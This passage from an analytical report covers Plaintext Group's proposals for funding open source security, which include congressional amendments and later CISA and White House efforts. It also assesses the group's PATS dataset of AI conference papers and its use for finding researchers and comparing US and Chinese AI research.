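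In 2022 Plaintext narrowed its open source work to federal policy, and in 2023 it was "not actively funding additional proposals", according to the repository. The word "additional" suggests it had funded some, but the repository's introduction names no recipients. In *The Software Stewardship Lab* (2026), Andrew Nesbitt, who develops Ecosyste.ms, writes that he has seen many good projects wind down when a grant ended or a sponsor's priorities changed, and that short grants push researchers to collect the same data repeatedly. Plaintext's programme, which he doesn't mention there, ended in much the same way.

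### Alternatives to a federal centre

The companies that profit from open source could pay for its security themselves. After the Log4j flaw, Behlendorf, in *Open Source Foundations Must Work Together to Prevent the Next Log4Shell Scramble*, promised grants from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry-backed group that he managed. He wanted tools and standards that developers would find practical, not "burdensome or bureaucratic". Companies know the code well and can probably act faster than a new federal office. But they have most reason to fund the software they use, and datefix may have no rich users. Even Google called for a public-private partnership to list critical projects, in a blog post published after it met White House officials in January 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google calls on U.S. government to do more to secure critical open-source* (2022).

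Voluntary standards are cheaper. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The good the not so good and the puzzling* describes CISA's work with five of the most widely used package repositories, the sites from which programmers download libraries. The repositories agreed to take steps in line with a voluntary framework, which includes measures such as requiring more than a password to log in. One change at a repository can protect thousands of projects without anyone having to rank them first. However, better logins don't give volunteers more time to fix flaws, and a single fix may take twenty hours.

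The Atlantic Council's *Avoiding the Success Trap* (2023) takes up the comparison with roads and bridges and argues that routine maintenance does more good in the long run than responding to crises. This argument supports Ramaswami's general case but counts against making an emergency fund the centrepiece.

Maintainers may have reason to be wary of a centre inside a security department. It would learn of flaws before anyone had fixed them, and other agencies of the same government exploit flaws for espionage. Publishing a project's rating could also bring its unpaid maintainer more demands without more help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Digital Technology Fund to secure and sustain open source software* proposes combining federal, private and philanthropic money in a fund under an independent nonprofit, which would keep the money at a distance from the state. This design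 seems more likely to win maintainers' trust, though a fund with many donors would still have to decide whose software comes first.

### What Congress did

The fiscal 2022 NDAA did not create the centre. MeriTalk listed other cybersecurity amendments in the House version, such as a five-year term for CISA's director. It is unclear whether any member offered the amendment Ramaswami wanted.

The idea got further in a different bill. Langevin's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 117–31* (2022), to a science and competitiveness bill called the America COMPETES Act, proposed at least four security centres, including a "Center for Open Source Software Security". Jim Langevin was a Democratic representative from Rhode Island who had served on the Solarium Commission. The Homeland Security science directorate would pay universities or federally funded research centres to run them, and CISA would tell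 the directorate which technologies to cover. This divided the work between the two bodies that Ramaswami had considered as possible homes for a centre. The amendment authorised $40 million in the first year, rising to $49 million in the fifth, for a total of $221 million across all the centres.

The House passed the COMPETES Act on 4 February 2022 by 222 votes to 210 (Ambrose, 2022). The bill included a section on the security centres (Chemical Facility Security News, 2022). The House had therefore approved a version of the centre, though not in an NDAA, and that version did not become law.

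Langevin next tried to amend the NDAA for fiscal 2023, together with Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, according to SC World's *A guide to House cyber amendments in the NDAA*. Langevin's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 117–54* (2022) no longer required a separate centre for open source, but it was closer to Ramaswami's plan for funding. It allowed grants to individual maintainers for audits, fixes, training and rewriting code in safer programming languages, with priority for components that CISA had identified. The January text had required centres to report new flaws to both the developers and CISA, which might have worried maintainers. The amendment required reports to CISA only "as appropriate".

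This attempt failed too, since a member offered much the same text as an amendment in June 2023 (House Rules Committee, 2023). A year later, Moolenaar's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–36* proposed an open source security centre under the Department of Defense, but no such centre appears to exist.

The most suggestive evidence that Plaintext influenced the amendments is that Langevin's first one is dated 27 January 2022, the day the Wall Street Journal article came out. The amendment and the article also both use the name "Center for Open Source Software Security", which differs from the name in Ramaswami's paper. Plaintext may have known about the amendment or talked to Langevin's staff. But the Solarium Commission is a simpler explanation, because Langevin had helped to write the recommendation that Plaintext was following. Neither amendment mentions Plaintext.

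### Federal policy after 2022

Herr testified about the Log4j flaw to the Senate's homeland security committee in February 2022, at the hearing *Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability*. That September the committee's leaders, Gary Peters and Rob Portman, introduced the Securing Open Source Software Act. It would have required CISA to develop a way to assess the risk of open source components and apply it to those that federal agencies use. Neither the bill nor a new version in 2023 became law. Herr's testimony may link the bill to Plaintext, but only weakly, since he had made his own proposal for a federal open source office before Ramaswami's paper came out.

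CISA went ahead with some of this without the bill. Its open source security roadmap of September 2023 included plans to learn which components agencies and critical infrastructure rely on, and to develop a framework for ranking the risks. CISA's outside advisers suggested that each infrastructure sector list its critical open source packages, and that a federal agency could vet packages for government use, as Jule Pattison-Gordon reported in Government Technology.

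In August 2024 the White House published a summary of public comments on open source security. Nextgov's *Strengthening open source* (2024) reports 12 activities planned for 2024 and 2025, with priorities including software supply chains, older components, and "bills of materials", which list a program's components. The Department of Homeland Security also began a project to find out where critical infrastructure uses open source.

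These efforts resemble Ramaswami's first recommendation, to identify critical code. The government did much less about his second, to pay for fixing it, probably because a list needs only staff time and cooperation, while a grant programme needs Congress to provide money every year.

Even the cheaper half became harder in 2025, when CISA lost about a third of its staff. The political argument was also shifting. In December 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the National Cyber Director about what he called a "critical national security risk" from open source, according to BakerHostetler's *Recent Inquiry from Senate Intelligence Committee Chair Puts Spotlight on Security Concerns*. Cotton was worried about developers working for foreign states, while Ramaswami had mainly worried about volunteers without enough support. Paying maintainers could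 help with both problems, since overworked volunteers have less time to check what strangers contribute.

AI has since changed what the money would need to pay for. it-daily's *Open-Source Security* describes a US export control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two leading AI models that could find software flaws at scale. The article argues that no single country should control sensitive security data and calls for an international system. This is a serious objection to a purely American centre, because a library's maintainers and users may live in dozens of countries. If AI makes flaws easy to find, bug bounties also become less useful, and maintainers need more paid time to check reports and release fixes.

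## Finding AI talent and comparing countries by conference papers

Plaintext also studied who was publishing at the main AI conferences and where they worked. It used the Plaintext AI Text Searcher (PATS), a searchable dataset of 19,861 papers. The group wanted funders to use PATS to find good researchers they had never heard of, and policymakers to use it to compare countries. Counting papers is a reasonable way to draw up a list of researchers, because someone can then read their papers. Ranking countries this way is riskier, because the ranking can depend on how one counts papers with authors in more than one country.

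### How PATS worked

The dataset covers every paper that five conferences published from 2013 to 2019, according to Plaintext Group's code repository for the project, *Plaintext AI Text Searcher (PATS)*.

| Conference | Subject | Papers |
|---|---|---:|
| AAAI | AI in general | 5,280 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 5,296 |
| ICLR | Machine learning, especially neural networks | 1,419 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 3,008 |
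| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 4,858 |
| **Total** | | **19,861** |

The group chose these conferences for their high h-index, a measure of influence. A conference or a person has an h-index of 50 if 50 of their papers have at least 50 citations each. A program collected the papers from the conferences' websites, and PATS tagged each one by institution, country and keyword. PATS used a spreadsheet to match institutions with countries, which someone would have had to keep updating for newer conferences.

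To find researchers who work on AI in education, a user would edit a settings file like this:

```
"keywords": ['education'],
"min_keyword_count": 5,
"export_csv": True
```

PATS then returns the papers in which the exact word "education" appears at least five times, and another setting ranks their authors by number of papers. The search therefore misses a paper on tutoring software that mentions only "students" and "lessons". It may also return a paper unrelated to schools that uses census data with an education column.

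The intended users of PATS included federal agencies that fund research, such as NSF, NASA and the National Institutes of Health; philanthropies, such as Schmidt Futures; and newspapers, such as the New York Times. The group suggested using PATS to find people who could nominate candidates for talent programmes, or to invite lesser-known academics to competitions.

The related reports call the system "Dewey". Plaintext Group's *Unheralded AI Researchers* credits Dewey with finding prolific authors over the same seven years, so Dewey and PATS are almost certainly the same system. The other report, *Understanding Chinese Tech in AI Research: Dewey Insights – China Series*, was probably the group's fullest use of the data to study China. Schmidt Futures lists its title, but neither its text nor its authors' names appear to be online, so its findings are unknown.

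### Credit for joint papers

PATS counts a paper with authors in two countries as a full paper for both. Suppose Americans write one paper, Chinese researchers write another, and a joint team writes a third. PATS credits each country with two papers, for a total of four instead of three. Splitting the credit for the joint paper equally would give each country a total of 1.5.

The countries tie under both rules in this example, but they won't if one of them collaborates more. If American researchers write three papers alone, while Chinese researchers write one alone and three with colleagues in Germany, China leads by 4 to 3 under the PATS rule, but the US leads by 3 to 2.5 with shared credit. Both results are legitimate. Full credit counts the papers a country contributed to, while shared credit roughly estimates how much of the work it did.

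If a user enters both the US and China in the country filter, PATS returns papers with an author in either country, not just those with authors in both. To count the joint papers, the user has to add the two countries' separate totals and subtract the combined total, which in the first example gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. The group's sample query for measuring American collaboration omits this step and returns every paper with an author at a US university, including papers with no foreign co-author.

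### The case for overlooked researchers

Plaintext Group argues in *Unheralded AI Researchers* that attention and money go to a few famous departments partly because they already have both. Carnegie Mellon published the most at these conferences and had recently received the most AI funding from the NSF. Companies such as Apple, Facebook and Google recruited from the same top ten schools. Yet Rutgers, New York University and the University of Maryland, all outside the top ten, published more than some Ivy League universities. The US News ranking the group used placed Maryland 16th and did not rank the other two.

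To adjust for size, the group divided each university's number of publications by its number of faculty. A department with 10 professors and 40 papers scores 4, while one with 50 professors and 150 papers scores 3. Rutgers and the University of California, San Diego do well on this measure, but it leaves out doctoral students and postdocs, who do much of the research. A department with few professors and big labs will therefore look unusually efficient.

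The group presents Maryland as a school that outperforms its reputation with fewer resources, and says that such schools are also highly efficient for their size. Yet it also lists Maryland with Harvard among the higher-ranked institutions that get more coverage and funding but have the lowest ratios. Both counts may be correct, because a large department can publish a lot in total and little per professor. That would still make Maryland a poor example of a school that achieves more with fewer resources.

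The paper also compares individuals, finding that Ming-Hsuan Yang of the University of California, Merced published more at top AI conferences than Milind Tambe, the highest-ranked researcher at Harvard. The comparison is less informative than it seems, partly because the two work in different fields. Yang works on computer vision, and CVPR alone supplies more than a quarter of the papers in PATS. Tambe is best known for work on systems of interacting agents, and the dataset omits AAMAS, the main specialist conference in that field. Tambe also moved to Harvard only in 2019, so most of the papers from this period come from an earlier job at the University of Southern California. Yang was already well known among computer vision researchers, if not to the press.

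### What paper counts miss

The group acknowledged many of these problems. It wrote in the PATS repository that five conferences were too few for some topics, and that a search on education, for instance, would need conferences on language processing. It also thought the choice of conferences favoured American authors, because many of them were based in the US.

PATS gives the five conferences equal weight, although the group considered AAAI and CVPR typically less prestigious than NeurIPS and ICML. AAAI and CVPR make up 53 percent of the dataset, so the equal weighting affects every total. PATS also lacks author order, which is probably a bigger problem for finding talent. In AI papers the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the head of the lab. Without author order, the tool will tend to put heads of large labs at the top of its lists, and these are the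 people funders are most likely to know already.

PATS also misses research that companies don't publish, and that gap may widen as researchers move to industry. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used data on 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia. This supports Plaintext's view that conference papers are a sign of talent, since employers seem to agree. It also means that a foundation using PATS would often compete with companies such as Google for the same researchers.

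A count of papers doesn't measure how good each one is, beyond showing that reviewers accepted it. The 2017 NeurIPS paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, counts the same as any other paper at the conference. Different measures of quality can also give different results. The Allen Institute for AI's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* found China gaining on the US in highly cited papers, while the US was still firmly ahead in best-paper awards.

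*Voices of Innovation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used three measures instead of one, listing the 100 US-based researchers with the most AI papers from 2010 to 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index. The lists had 300 places but only 217 different people, so at least 134 people must have been on only one list. Whom a search finds therefore depends heavily on the measure. Of the 100 most-cited researchers, 61 worked in industry, far more than on the other two lists, so a search that ranks people by number of papers would tend to miss many of these industry researchers.

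CSET's method has its own weaknesses. Its top author averaged 75 papers a year and may not have contributed much to each. Well-connected researchers also tend to cite one another and overlook people who are early in their careers or at less famous institutions. Conference reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, so acceptances may be fairer to outsiders than citations are. Adding citations to PATS might therefore have made it worse at finding the people Plaintext was looking for.

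CSET worked from about 3.2 million AI papers, roughly 160 times as many as PATS had. Plaintext's claim that its dataset was 50 to 100 times larger than any other "of its kind" is therefore true only if the comparison is limited to the narrow kind it described, datasets of a few hundred papers that people had analysed by hand.

In both studies, famous institutions dominate. CSET found that 62 percent of its leading researchers had worked at ten institutions, with Google first. But one of the ten is the entire University of California system, so CSET would have counted a professor at Merced as working at a top-ten institution. Plaintext's breakdown by campus is better for finding people like Yang.

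### Competition with China as a reason to act

The group's policy papers used other countries' progress to make their proposals seem urgent. Mitchell and colleagues did this most directly in their case for public datasets, writing that there was "little time to waste" as competition with China intensified. They pointed to Chinese government investment and data-sharing partnerships with technology companies. In their view, China had put products such as facial recognition and automated loan decisions into wide use before the US, even though Chinese AI papers were cited less on average than American ones. They wanted the US to catch up on data and deployment so it could shape the global rules for AI.

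For these claims, Plaintext Group's *Report Endnotes* cites articles from CNBC, Bloomberg and Nature. PATS did not record citations, so it would not have helped with the claim about them.

Strahm and Houed made the argument more vaguely. They warned that many nations had "surged ahead" in building AI-driven societies while the US left its data unused, but they did not name China. Ramaswami worried about foreign adversaries who exploit weak software, including the Chinese army members behind the Equifax breach. That is a stronger reason to act, because a flaw in widely used code is dangerous whichever country leads in AI.

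There are serious reasons to treat AI as a contest. In 2017 China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and in 2021 the national commission that Eric Schmidt chaired warned that the US was not sufficiently prepared. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that the outcome will shape the global balance of power for decades. It says that China's freely available models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics, and that this use generates real-world data. Mitchell and colleagues raised a similar worry five years earlier, arguing that China was ahead in putting AI to use.

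Critics think the idea of an AI race with China mainly serves the companies that promote it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms invoked China to oppose regulation and win defence contracts. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The article also argues that American officials misread Chinese policy. China's main plan for applying AI across its economy does not mention artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and its latest five-year plan refers to it only cautiously. Critics also worry that talk of a race makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

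Much of this criticism is about a race to build the most powerful system, which was not what Plaintext had in mind. Its picture of China, as a country intent on applying AI widely, is close to the critics' own. But its proposals follow only weakly from that picture. Better traffic data would help American cities whatever China did, and none of the six activities Mitchell and colleagues proposed was designed to answer a particular Chinese programme. Facial recognition and automated lending are also odd things to envy in a paper about AI for good. The paper seems to have discussed China mostly to get the attention of a new administration.

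### How the balance has changed since 2019

The US was well ahead at the top conferences when the PATS data ended. *Global AI talent flows* (2021), a blog post that quotes a study of NeurIPS 2019, reports that nearly 60 percent of top-tier researchers worked at American universities and companies. More than two-thirds of those in the US had earned their first degrees in other countries, and China was the largest source of top-tier researchers, at 29 percent. PATS would have missed these origins because it recorded where authors worked, not where they came from.

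China's share of authors at the AAAI conference rose from 10 percent in 2012 to 23 percent in 2017, while the American share fell from 41 to 34 percent, according to Quartz's *China is the rising artificial intelligence power*.

By 2026 the US lead had gone, and whether China was ahead depended on how papers were counted. Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist, analysed more than 5,000 papers accepted at that year's ICLR, over three times as many as PATS had for the same conference across seven years. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reported that, in a widely shared chart, mainland China had about 44 percent of the total among the top 50 institutions and the US about 32 percent. When Lopushanskyy split the credit for each paper among its institutions, China had 28.1 percent and the US 28.3 percent.

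The first of these counts gave every institution on a paper full credit, so a paper by three Chinese universities counted three times for China, whereas PATS would have counted it once. The first count was also limited to the top 50 institutions, while the second seems to include all of them, which would explain why both countries' shares fell. A ranking by first author avoids double counting, and Chinese universities still took the top four places in it, with Tsinghua first at 174 papers.

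These figures are not exactly comparable with those from 2019, which come from a different conference and count people instead of papers. But the change from a large American lead to near parity is probably too big to be due to the differences in method alone.

Broader counts favour China more. In 2024 it published as much AI research as the US, the UK and the EU combined and received over 40 percent of the world's citations, according to a report covered in Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*. Such totals depend on which databases are included, and CSET's *Counting AI Research* notes that adding a major Chinese-language source can change the results. China's high citation total is also compatible with the lower average that Mitchell and colleagues mentioned, because a country that publishes enough papers can receive the most citations even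 if each paper gets fewer.

Stanford's AI Index, quoted by the South China Morning Post, found in April 2026 that the US still leads in the most advanced models and in private investment. But China can produce strong researchers at home. The Hoover Institution studied the researchers behind papers from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. It found that 145 of the 271 with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, a slightly smaller share than a year earlier.

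The two countries' researchers also still work together a great deal. Ellis (2025) reported in *New report shows China dominates in AI research* that China was the strongest collaborator of AI researchers in the US, the UK and the EU. Under the PATS rule, every joint paper raises both countries' totals.

Political disputes may soon make conference papers a less reliable way to compare countries' AI research. China's Computer Federation urged scientists to boycott NeurIPS over US sanctions rules, according to *This Week in NLP #384*, a newsletter summarising a story in The Register. If many Chinese researchers stayed away, a tool like PATS would show a fall in Chinese research even if they were publishing just as much elsewhere.
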